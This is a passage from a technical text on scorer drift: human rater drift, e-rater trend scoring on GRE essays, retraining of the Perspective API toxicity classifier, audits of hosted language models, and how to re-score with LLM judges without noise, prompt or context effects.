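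If every student takes some stations early and others late, the drift largely evens out in the total score. It can still matter if students must pass a minimum number of stations, or if one group always goes after another. Yeates and colleagues suggest changing the order of the groups from day to day, though they doubt that an effect this small justifies the trouble.

### A scoring engine as the fixed point

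A recording keeps the performance constant, and a programme can also keep one scorer constant to check the others for drift. Zhang (2013) notes in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* that an automated system will give an essay exactly the same score on every occasion, which is true as long as nobody updates the system. If an unchanged system and human raters score the same stream of essays, a change in writing quality should move both averages. If only the human average moves, the raters may have drifted.

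ETS had the data to try this on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school. Candidates write one essay about an issue and one about an argument. A human rater and ETS's scoring engine, e-rater, both score each essay, but the engine's score never counts toward the result. If the two scores roughly agree, the human score counts, and if they don't, a second human scores the essay.

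Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014) analysed about 356,000 essays written between October 2008 and June 2009. Their chapter, *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, appears in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, edited by Wendler and Bridgeman (2014). When ETS tested e-rater before introducing it, e-rater's average score was practically equal to the human average. In the 2008–2009 essays, the two averages differed by 0.20 standard deviations.

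The scores were equal at the start partly by design. Zhang explains that such engines usually learn from essays that humans have graded, so a frozen engine partly preserves those raters' standard, including their mistakes. One possible reason for the gap is therefore that human raters had since become stricter.

But the essays may also have changed in ways that the engine and the raters score differently. E-rater combines eight measured features, among them grammar, organization, mechanics (which includes spelling), and word length, and does not understand an essay's argument. Trapani and colleagues compared these features in the new essays with those in essays from 2006–2007, and flagged every difference of more than 0.10 standard deviations. In the issue essays, the mechanics score, average word length, and number of words had changed. E-rater does not use the number of words directly,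 but two of its features are closely related to it. In the argument essays, word usage and average word length had changed. The researchers could not explain these changes. If candidates had begun to use longer words without reasoning any better, for example, the engine might have given higher scores while the raters rightly did not.

Essays written or revised by a language model could have a similar effect today. ETS's *AI Assisted Writing Implications for Automated Scoring* reports important differences between AI-generated and human-written GRE essays in a study that used trained raters and e-rater. The problem mainly concerns unsupervised writing, so it is less likely to affect the GRE itself.

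Candidates might also have adapted to the engine on purpose. Zhang mentions complicated words, formulaic language and padding as possible tactics. In one experiment, an earlier version of e-rater gave its highest score to a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while human raters gave it the lowest possible score. ETS has since fixed that problem. On the GRE, candidates had little to gain from such tactics, because an essay that only the engine scored highly would go to a second human rater. Adaptation is therefore a less likely explanation here than on a test where the engine's score counts, although candidates may not have known that it didn't count on the GRE.

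Finally, the gap can widen because the mix of candidates changes, even if neither the human examiners nor the engine does. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, address notable differences between human and e-rater averages for certain demographic groups on the GRE. If such a group makes up a larger share of candidates, the overall gap grows. But the mix would have to change a lot to widen the gap by 0.20 standard deviations. Even if one group's gap were half a standard deviation larger than everyone else's, an increase of 5 percentage points in its share would add only 0.025 standard deviations.

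To find out how much of the gap comes from the raters, ETS needed its current raters to score old essays. Let E be the engine's average score, H₀ the average from the earlier raters and H₁ the average from the current ones. The growth of the gap then splits into two parts:

[E(new) − H₁(new)] − [E(old) − H₀(old)] = [H₀(old) − H₁(old)] + {[E(new) − H₁(new)] − [E(old) − H₁(old)]}

As in the chatbot example, the first bracket on the right is the verifier part, which here is how much stricter the current raters are on the old essays. The part in braces is the material part, the difference between the gaps on new and old essays when the current raters score both. If the current raters scored the old essays 0.20 standard deviations lower than the earlier raters did, rater drift would account for the whole gap. If they gave the same scores as before, the essays would have to explain the gap. If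 they scored them 0.12 lower, the remaining 0.08 would come from the essays, or from raters who had become stricter only towards the kind of essay that is now more common.

This re-scoring does not separate a general change in writing from deliberate adaptation or a new mix of candidates, because all three affect the part in braces. A programme can check for a new mix by comparing the gap within each group of candidates. To look for adaptation, it could have experts read the essays that the engine scored much higher than the raters did.

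Trapani and colleagues had current raters score the same essays again to explore whether human scoring had become more severe. They concluded that monitoring the difference between human and engine scores helps keep the meaning of GRE writing scores consistent. This supports using the gap as an alarm, since monitoring it takes almost no extra work once an engine scores every essay. But several features of the essays had also changed, so the 0.20 cannot serve directly as an estimate of how far the raters drifted. A programme that added it to the human scores might be correcting for changes in the writing.

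They also found that e-rater's scores correlated with the other sections of the GRE about as well as human scores did. This supports the engine as a measure of ability, but it does not show whether the engine or the human raters changed, because a correlation, like the odds ratio, can stay the same when raters become stricter overall. A programme should not take the engine's quality for granted either. *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (2014), an ETS report, investigates methods for monitoring both automated and human scoring.

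ETS has also used trend scoring on GRE essays without the engine. In another chapter of the collection edited by Wendler and Bridgeman, Frédéric Robin and Sooyeon Kim describe how, in March 2012 and again in August, raters rescored papers from 1,308 candidates who had taken the test in autumn 2011. The papers were chosen at random, and the raters could not tell them from new ones. The average score on the 0 to 6 scale was 3.53 in March and 3.56 in August, and the distributions were nearly identical. The difference is about 0.03 standard deviations, far less than the earlier gap between raters and engine. The raters' standard was therefore stable over those five months, but the comparison leaves out the original scores from autumn 2011, so it would not show a change before March.

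## A toxicity scorer that changed behind an unchanged name

ETS knows when e-rater changes because it develops the engine itself, but researchers who use another company's scorer often don't know when it changes. For almost a decade, many researchers measured abusive language with Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A user sends it a short text, and a classifier on Google's servers returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1, along with scores for threats, insults and other attributes. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

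Jigsaw launched the service in 2017. By February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. In 61 of them, researchers used its scores to evaluate language models, for instance to compare how often different models produce toxic text.

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time without changing the service's name, and users could not request an older version. A score therefore depended on the date of the request. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all. A researcher who compared a score from an earlier paper with a new one might be comparing the output of two versions of the classifier.

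### An update that was an improvement

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain its first classifier, which rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed model cards, short documents that describe how well a model works for different groups of people. One of the paper's two examples compared the first version of the toxicity classifier with the fifth, the latest at the time.

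The test inserted different identity terms into template sentences, some toxic and some harmless. For each term, the researchers measured how well the scores separated the toxic sentences from the harmless ones. Version 1 did poorly for several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Jigsaw then worked to reduce this bias, and version 5 performed more evenly across terms. Template sentences cover only a small part of what people write, and most of the paper's authors worked at Google. The card is therefore good evidence that Jigsaw reduced this bias, but not that the classifier improved overall.

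An improvement to a scorer makes old and new scores just as hard to compare as a deterioration does. Suppose a researcher scored a forum for gay users with version 1 and scored its new posts a year later with version 5. The average toxicity score would probably have fallen even if people wrote as before, and the researcher might have credited the forum's moderators for the drop.

### The same texts in 2020 and 2023

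Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much the scores had changed. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. It contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. Each sentence is split in two, so that a model can be prompted with the first half and continue it. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same sentences with Perspective again.

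| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 and above | 25,000 | 5,228 |

They also scored the prompts separately, counting a prompt as toxic if its score was above 0.5. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

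The largest changes look like corrections. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that began by explaining what arthropods are fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several prompts with unusual compound swear words rose by 0.5 or more. But these are the most extreme cases, and the researchers had no human labels to check the other 10,000 against.

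Part of the drop is probably regression to the mean, as in the school tests. The dataset's creators picked the sentences by their 2020 scores and took far more high-scoring ones than a random sample of web text would contain. Some of those scores were high only because of mistakes like the one about the football club. A later classifier may not repeat those mistakes, even if it is just as strict with web text in general.

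Texts written by language models are better evidence of a general drop, because nobody had picked them by score. Pozzobon (2023), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity for toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62, although its continuations were the same as in 2020. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. The models' values also fell for non-toxic prompts, where regression to the mean would have raised scores if anything.

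### Rankings that mixed dates

The drop matters more when the models in a comparison were scored on different days, as they were in the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a benchmark from Stanford University. HELM's maintainers added models over time, scored each model's outputs when they added it, and left the scores unchanged. In April 2023, when the benchmark was less than six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the stored outputs of all 37 models.

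HELM's main measure of toxicity is the share of a model's outputs that Perspective rates as toxic. For outputs that followed toxic prompts, this share changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. With the least toxic model ranked first, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th to 23rd. The share for text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1%, but the model fell three places because others moved past it.

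The models that had joined most recently kept the same scores when they were re-scored. Random variation or a mistake in how the researchers sent the texts would probably have changed those scores too, so the changes for older models almost certainly come from the classifier.

However, the changes in rank make the shift look larger than it was. Text-curie-001 gained its twelve places when its rate fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The published rates imply that each model had about 1,100 outputs in this part of the benchmark, so each rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, and many of the ranks were already uncertain before the re-scoring.

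Comparing scores from different dates can also make a new method look better than it is. A late 2022 paper proposed UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, and compared it with older techniques using scores from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored all the outputs, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although its paper was only a few months old. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large drop. The older techniques' values also fell, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in its own paper.

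### Why the prompts need new scores too

HELM reports results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and the prompt scores from 2020 decide which group a prompt belongs to. Two sets of scores therefore enter each result. The output scores measure the model's toxicity, and the prompt scores only sort the outputs. Pozzobon and colleagues calculated the results in three ways, which for text-curie-001 gives these shares of toxic outputs:

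| Scores used | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores for outputs and prompts | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| New scores for outputs, published scores for prompts | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| New scores for both | 12.8% | 2.1% |

The middle row reflects common practice, in which researchers scored a new model's outputs with Perspective but took the prompt scores from the published dataset. In the conference version of their paper, Pozzobon and colleagues call this combination incorrect because the two sets of scores come from conflicting versions of the classifier.

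The 9.0% figure is meant to measure how often the model writes something toxic after a toxic prompt. But the published rates imply that about 223 of HELM's 1,000 prompts were toxic by the old scores and only 116 by the new ones. Almost half of the prompts behind the 9.0% were therefore not toxic by the standard the researchers applied to the outputs. Non-toxic prompts lead to fewer toxic outputs, so including them lowers the figure and makes the model look safer than it is.

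Both shares rose between the middle row and the last, although no output's score changed. About 107 prompts moved from the toxic group to the non-toxic group. By the new scores, roughly 5% of the outputs that followed these prompts were toxic. That is lower than the share in the group they left and higher than the share in the group they joined, so the move raised both shares.

The mixed scores can even reverse a result. Another OpenAI model, text-babbage-001, went from 10.4% with published scores to 9.5% with mixed scores, which moved it up from 32nd place to 27th. With new scores for both outputs and prompts, it had 14.6%, which would put it in about 34th place. That rank is also uncertain because only 116 toxic prompts were left, but the consistent scores give no evidence that the model should have moved up.

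The first two rows are still the right comparison for measuring drift alone, because both contain the same outputs in the same groups. The classifier had become more lenient, and the share of toxic outputs over all 1,000 prompts fell from about 4.1% to 3.3%, but someone who compared the first row with the last would conclude that it had become stricter. A statement about how a model responds to toxic prompts, however, requires both sets of scores to come from the same classifier.

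Any comparison across dates therefore requires re-scoring every item it uses, including items used only to sort the data. The team with the chatbot could make the same mistake if its judge also decides which customer questions are difficult. If the team re-scores the March answers but keeps the March difficulty labels, its new averages for "difficult questions" will combine two standards.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers re-score a fixed control set of texts whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should re-score all earlier models and mark or remove any results they can't update. Re-scoring earlier models is possible only if researchers publish their models' outputs, not just the scores. Pozzobon and colleagues advise readers to treat scores without published outputs as outdated.

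### After the service closes

Soon nobody will be able to repeat the re-scoring, because Jigsaw is shutting down the service. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service remains active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw set a February 2026 deadline for new access requests, and it does not help users move to another service.

To preserve some of the data needed for re-scoring, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and compare its scores with those Perspective gave near the end of its operation, but the archive doesn't show how Perspective would have scored a text from 2027. It contains only identifiers and scores, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

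Switching to another hosted scorer may cause the same problem again. OpenAI's free moderation service, for example, uses a model name that ends in "latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind that name. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new projects use models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. A researcher who keeps a copy of such a model can re-score old texts with it for as long as the software runs.

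### When an audit result expires

Organisations can't always choose a scorer they control, and they increasingly use hosted language models for decisions about people. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asks how long an audit of such a model remains valid. In this audit, a language model reads a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decides whether to invest and how much. The pitch stays the same while the founder's name and university vary, so differences in the amounts show which founders the model favours. Repeating the audit later is a form of re-scoring.

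Facchini sent identical prompts to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and September 2026, with 5,400 calls each time. The model's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French over White American names fell from 0.30 to zero. Another repeat five weeks later gave 0.38 and 0.07, much smaller changes than those over the year. The nine effects in the audit changed significantly as a group (p = 0.005), but none did individually once Facchini treated the founders' names as the unit of analysis and corrected for multiple tests. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the model's pattern of preferences changed, but only weak evidence about any single preference.

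Two kinds of change could have caused this. In what Facchini calls version drift, the provider keeps the model but delivers it differently, for example with new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Google did this in October 2026, when it began to redirect requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective was also product drift by this definition.

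Re-scoring can detect both kinds of change but can't tell them apart, and Facchini doesn't claim to know which one affected GPT-4.1. The difference matters for prevention because a provider that gives a model a dated name promises not to replace it, but how the model is delivered can still change.

Facchini considers an audit result valid as long as it correctly describes what the audited name returns. The result expires when the provider changes what the name returns, and neither the audit report nor the model's answers reveal the change. A result can expire even if the bias it found persists. The preference for elite universities appeared in all sixteen runs, across models from five providers, but ranged in size from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. An investment fund could still use the 2025 audit as evidence that such models tend to favour elite graduates, but not to estimate how strongly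 its current model does. Facchini developed this theory after seeing the 2025 and September 2026 data, so those results illustrate it more than they test it.

Some rules let an audit stand for longer than providers promise to keep a model available. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. The providers in Facchini's study promise zero to six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months where their own policies said six. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the provider changes the model, which works for changes the provider announces. But OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, and it gives no dates. An organisation that waits for an announcement will miss these changes, so it also needs to repeat at least part of the audit on a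 regular schedule.

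## Changes with no new version: repeated runs, prompts and earlier context

A judge can give a stored answer a different verdict even if its provider has changed nothing. The model picks its words partly at random, a colleague may have reworded the prompt, and earlier text in the conversation may influence the verdict. When a team compares old and new scores, it can mistake any of these effects for a new model version. The team therefore needs to know how much verdicts vary when the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, stay the same.

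### How often a judge disagrees with itself

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one. For the median question the figure was 4% or 6%, depending on the model, but for eight of the 29 questions it was above 20%.

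The figure that matters for re-scoring is the chance that two runs disagree, which is different from the 13.6%. If 14% of the verdicts on a question go against the majority, two verdicts picked at random differ about 24% of the time, because either one can be the minority verdict. Allowing for variation between questions, Yagubyan's figures imply that two runs would disagree on between 14% and 21% of the questions, ignoring ties.

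The test was deliberately hard, since both answers were usually good. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the flips probably came from the change in order. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open-weight judges repeated every verdict on 100 pairs when the order stayed the same, but changed 19 to 47 of them when the answers were swapped.

Many teams set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word. In Yagubyan's test, this reduced the average from about 14% to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four newer judges ten times each at temperature zero on one cloud platform, and the reported model version did not change. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%,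 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari suspects the cause is tiny rounding differences that depend on how the servers group requests, but did not test this.

The flip rate also depends on the items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined Jev, a judge that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. In five passes over a set of chemistry answers, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5. A set of close calls will produce many more flips than a set of obvious cases, so a team can't use a published figure for the same judge as its noise floor.

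### Measuring the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, a team scores its stored items twice on the same day with the same version, prompt and settings, and counts how many verdicts change. The team has to switch off caching, because saved replies would make the judge look perfectly consistent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports one such check, with the cache bypassed, in which a language-model judge called Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 pairs. The verdict changed on the other 13%, which is only a rough estimate of the noise floor because there were so few pairs.

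Suppose the team with the chatbot has 1,000 stored answers that the judge marked as pass or fail. The judge's new version disagrees with the old one on 14% of them, but two runs of the new version disagree with each other on 12%, so most of the disagreement between versions would have occurred without an update.

The difference of 2 percentage points doesn't mean that the update changed 2% of the verdicts. Let p be the chance that the old version passes a particular answer and q the chance that the new version does. Two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the new one with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

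p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If both versions have a noise floor of 12%, the 2 points are the average of (p − q)² over all answers. They could come from 20 answers that went from always passing to always failing, or from a 14-percentage-point shift in every answer's chance of passing, since 0.14² is about 0.02.

The formula requires the noise floor of both versions. If the old version's floor was 16%, the average floor is 14% and there is no sign of a change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* contains a real case of unequal floors. Among the top 30% of research proposals by score, 38% changed between two runs of an old Mistral judge, but only 2.7% changed between two runs of its successor. Between the two versions, about 34% changed, which is less than the old judge's floor but 14 points more than the average of the two floors. A team should therefore score its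 items twice with the old version while it is still available, as NAEP does by collecting second scores in the first year.

With 1,000 answers, the 2 points could also be chance, because their standard error is roughly 1.5 points. The direction of the flips is often more informative than their number. Random flips go from pass to fail about as often as from fail to pass, as long as the team didn't select the answers by their old verdicts. Of the 140 flips between versions, about 70 should go each way, with a standard deviation of 6. If 100 go from pass to fail and 40 go the other way, the new version is almost certainly stricter, and the pass rate has fallen by 6 points. This comparison is McNemar's test.

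### Small edits to the judge's prompt

Teams often tidy up a judge's prompt without expecting the scores to change. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested the effect of rewording with 880 items and 25 judges. They asked each judge about an item twice with one wording and twice with another. For example, one prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct and another whether it was accurate. The effect of rewording is the agreement between two runs of the same prompt minus the agreement between the two prompts.

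Rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 3 to 6 points on three tasks with only two possible verdicts. This difference is plausible because a numerical scale gives a judge more borderline cases. The researchers checked that both wordings called for the same kind of answer, but nobody independent confirmed that they called for the same judgment, so some of the drop may come from real differences in meaning.

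Subtracting the noise floor can make an erratic judge look stable. On coherence, Llama 3 8B always repeated its rating when the prompt stayed the same, but only 67% of the time when the wording changed. One DeepSeek V4 Flash judge repeated its rating 63% of the time in either case. When a judge's ratings already vary this much under the same prompt, rewording can't lower agreement much further, so it appears to have no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of items. Likewise, if disagreement between two versions is only slightly above a high noise floor, that is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

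Zhu's *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a study from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, reports a much larger effect. Zhu had models from three providers score a fixed set of model outputs out of 10, with each model judging only the other two providers' outputs. The outputs were supposed to have three sections.

Zhu scored eight of Gemini's outputs with ChatGPT under three versions of the judge's prompt. The average score was 0 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. The judge marked all eight outputs as lacking the required structure with the first prompt, and none with the other two. Eight outputs are too few to estimate how often prompt edits change scores this much, but noise is unlikely to explain a change in all eight verdicts.

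The choice of judge prompt also affects the study's other main result, which concerns the prompt given to the models that wrote the outputs. When Zhu made that prompt's formatting instructions less explicit, structural failures rose from 8 to 34 of 48 outputs under the first judge prompt. Those 34 appear to include the eight Gemini outputs, in which case a different judge prompt would have reduced the count to 26 for the same outputs. Zhu advises teams to use a fixed version of the judge's prompt and never to pool scores from different versions.

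### An earlier audit in the same conversation

The prompt can also stay the same while the conversation before it changes. In software that checks and corrects work, a model often reports an error, repairs it and then checks the next item in the same session. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) tested whether earlier checks and repairs affect the next verdict.

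The models had to decide whether step-by-step solutions to maths problems contained an error. Human annotators had already confirmed that the solutions in the main test were correct, so any reported error was a false alarm. The request to check a solution was identical down to the last byte in every condition, and only the earlier conversation differed:

- **No context:** The model saw only the solution it had to check.
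- **Filler:** The model had already restated another maths problem in its own words, in an exchange as long as an audit.
- **Ordinary audit:** The model had already checked a correct solution to another problem and then, when asked, produced a "corrected" version.
- **Audit of a real error:** The same exchange, but about a solution that was actually wrong.

For each condition, the researchers reused 50 earlier audits that the model being tested had produced itself. They tested 465 correct solutions, with eight answers per solution in each condition, and repeated the experiment with five wordings of the request. The table shows the results for the main wording.

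| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms with no context | 18.5% | 23.2% | 69.1% |
| Filler, compared with no context | +1.58 points | −0.18 | −0.30 |
| Ordinary audit, compared with filler | −4.00 | −3.59 | −8.83 |
| Audit of a real error, compared with no context | −3.27 | −7.30 | −12.09 |

The comparison with filler shows that an earlier audit made the models more lenient, beyond any effect of a longer conversation. False alarms fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. The part of the audit that mattered most varied by model, and the researchers don't claim to have found a single mechanism.

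In Ministral, false alarms were 5.62 points lower after an audit that found a real error than after an ordinary one, and the difference had the same sign with all five wordings. Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite earlier work by Temkit in which negative histories made judgments more negative. If Ministral had drifted toward the tone of the conversation in the same way, an audit that found a real error should have made it report more errors. Neither tone nor a tendency to repeat the earlier verdict can therefore fully explain Ministral's results.

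The contrast is much less informative for the two Qwen models. In 37 of Qwen3.6-27B's 50 supposed repairs of a real error, the model ended by calling the solution correct, so the condition hardly differed from an ordinary audit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed a clear difference with only one of the five wordings. Even for Ministral, the faulty solutions may have differed from the correct ones in content and difficulty. Ministral may also have inferred from an obvious error how serious an error must be to be worth reporting.

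To check whether the models were also missing more errors, the researchers ran the ordinary audit with 929 faulty solutions as well. Compared with no context, the share of errors that the models missed rose by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 percentage points, in the order of the table, while false alarms fell by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points. The models were less likely to report an error, and the researchers could not detect any improvement in how well the models told correct solutions from faulty ones.

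The trade-off was still worthwhile in this test. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 to be plainly wrong, so Ministral had plenty of room to be more lenient. Greater leniency could hurt a team whose judge rarely raises false alarms, or one for which missed errors have serious consequences.

The direction of the effect may not hold for other judges. The researchers first tested whether each model responded to explicit hints to be strict or lenient, and excluded two Gemma models that did not. In one of the excluded models, an earlier audit increased false alarms by 1.58 points. All the models were open-weight, and all the items were maths problems.

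For re-scoring, the size of the shift matters more than its direction. Ministral reported an error in 69.1% of correct solutions with no earlier context and in 62.6% after an ordinary audit. A team that collected its first set of verdicts in fresh sessions and its second in a session that already contained an audit might conclude that the provider had released a more lenient model.

### When the judge sees the old score

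Old scores are stored next to the items, so a team could easily include them in the new prompt by accident. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The prompt either gave no history or said that the text was a revision and had an earlier score. The earlier score was random and always below 4, the threshold for acceptance.

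The note lowered the average score in all eight models, although in one the fall was too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest fall, 0.71 points, and accepted the texts 22 percentage points less often. The note also mentioned a revision and the number of attempts, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from the earlier score. It also doesn't show what a high earlier score would do.

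A second test came closer to re-scoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 222 business messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's mistake 66% of the time when it was not shown the old label, and 82% of the time when the label was in the prompt. A team that left the old labels in the prompt would therefore have seen the verdict change on 18% of these messages instead of 34%, and would have underestimated how much the two verifiers differ.

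Telling the judge to ignore the earlier score does not work reliably. In another part of the message test, a warning removed the average loss of accuracy. But on a text that GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 5, the earlier score lowered the result by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points. When the model saw no earlier score, the warning raised its scores by 0.26 points and the request for reasoning raised them by 0.21. A team that added a warning only for re-scoring would therefore introduce a new prompt effect while trying to remove the old score's influence.

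### How to re-score without these effects

A team can avoid most of these effects by controlling what the judge receives:

1. **Start a new session for every item.** The prompt should contain only what the judge received the first time, with no earlier audits, repairs or verdicts.
2. **Hide the old result.** This includes the old score, the label, the date and any note that the item is a repeat. The team can join the old and new scores by item number afterwards.
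3. **Mix the runs.** If both versions are available, the team should send them the items in random order over the same period, so that a temporary problem with the servers affects both. This also guards against order effects like those in human examiners, should some context carry over after all.
4. **Control the order of paired answers.** A new random order would add flips that have nothing to do with the version. The team should reuse the recorded order or, better, give both versions every pair in both orders. Repeating one order can't reveal a bias towards it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found two judges among 21 that almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured one position.
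5. **Record the prompt and all settings.** These include the temperature, the output limit, the required format of the reply and the program that reads it. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the software could not read about 24% of Gemini's verdicts, so the main study used the provider's interface to enforce a fixed format for the judge's reply. Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded a pilot in which one wrong setting had made the judge so inconsistent that the whole effect of rewording disappeared.
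6. **Run each version at least twice.** Ayyagari recommends five or more runs for leaderboards. For a verdict on a single item, Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of 50 runs 95% of the time on average, but even 50 runs were not enough to reach that level for the closest calls.

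## Three replaced judges on the same research proposals

If neither the noise floor nor a change in the prompt or context explains the changed verdicts, the cause is probably a new version of the judge. The team then has to decide whether to use that version and what to do with the scores from the old one. People often expect newer judges to be stricter. If so, the decision would be easy, because the team could correct for a lower average.

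*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested this expectation on three judges with downloadable weights: Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral Small. An older and a newer version of each judge scored the same research proposals with the same prompt. The researchers recorded the exact revision of the weights, so no provider could replace a model partway through the study. They also fixed the prompts, hypotheses and analysis scripts for each stage before the judges scored anything in that stage.

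The 348 proposals come from *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark of machine-learning research plans that Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built from papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026. They extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, left out the results, and labelled the plan by the soundness scores that reviewers had given the paper. The labels are only a rough guide to a plan's soundness, because the reviewers had also seen the results. The benchmark also leaves out papers with middling scores, so it probably contains few of the borderline cases on which two judges disagree most.

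The researchers set aside 48 proposals as an anchor set. Of these, 12 are clean, 12 have known flaws and 24 are ordinary. The other 300 form the pool, which shows how the judges treat proposals that nobody picked for their flaws.

### Origin, order and resolution

In symbols, the study's model of a judge, which assesses work on several weighted criteria, is:

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of proposal x, w lists the weights, and b is the offset. The function g turns the total into the final score s(x), and a higher total never leads to a lower score. A new version can differ in b, w or g.

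Suppose the old judge gives soundness and novelty a weight of one half each, adds no offset and reports the total as it is. The last three columns show how four invented proposals score when only one part of the formula changes.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | New offset b | New weights w | Flatter g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
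| C | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | | | 6.75 | 7.75 | 6.75 | 7 |

A team that doesn't want to rescore all its old items can try to recalibrate, which means converting old scores to the new scale using a rule that depends only on the old score. If b rises by 1, the origin of the scale has moved, and the team can add 1 to every old score. If g is curved, the shift is larger in some parts of the scale than in others, but a rule still exists because the order of the proposals stays the same.

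The new weights are three quarters for soundness and one quarter for novelty. B and C trade places in the order, although the average is still 6.75. C and D both scored 6 before and now score 7 and 5. Any rule that converts old scores to new ones must give C and D the same number and will be wrong for at least one of them, so the new judge has to score the proposals again.

In the last column, g pulls every total nine tenths of the way towards 7 and the judge rounds to whole numbers, so every new score is 7. The rule "replace every score with 7" would reproduce the new scores perfectly, but the new scores no longer help anyone choose a proposal.

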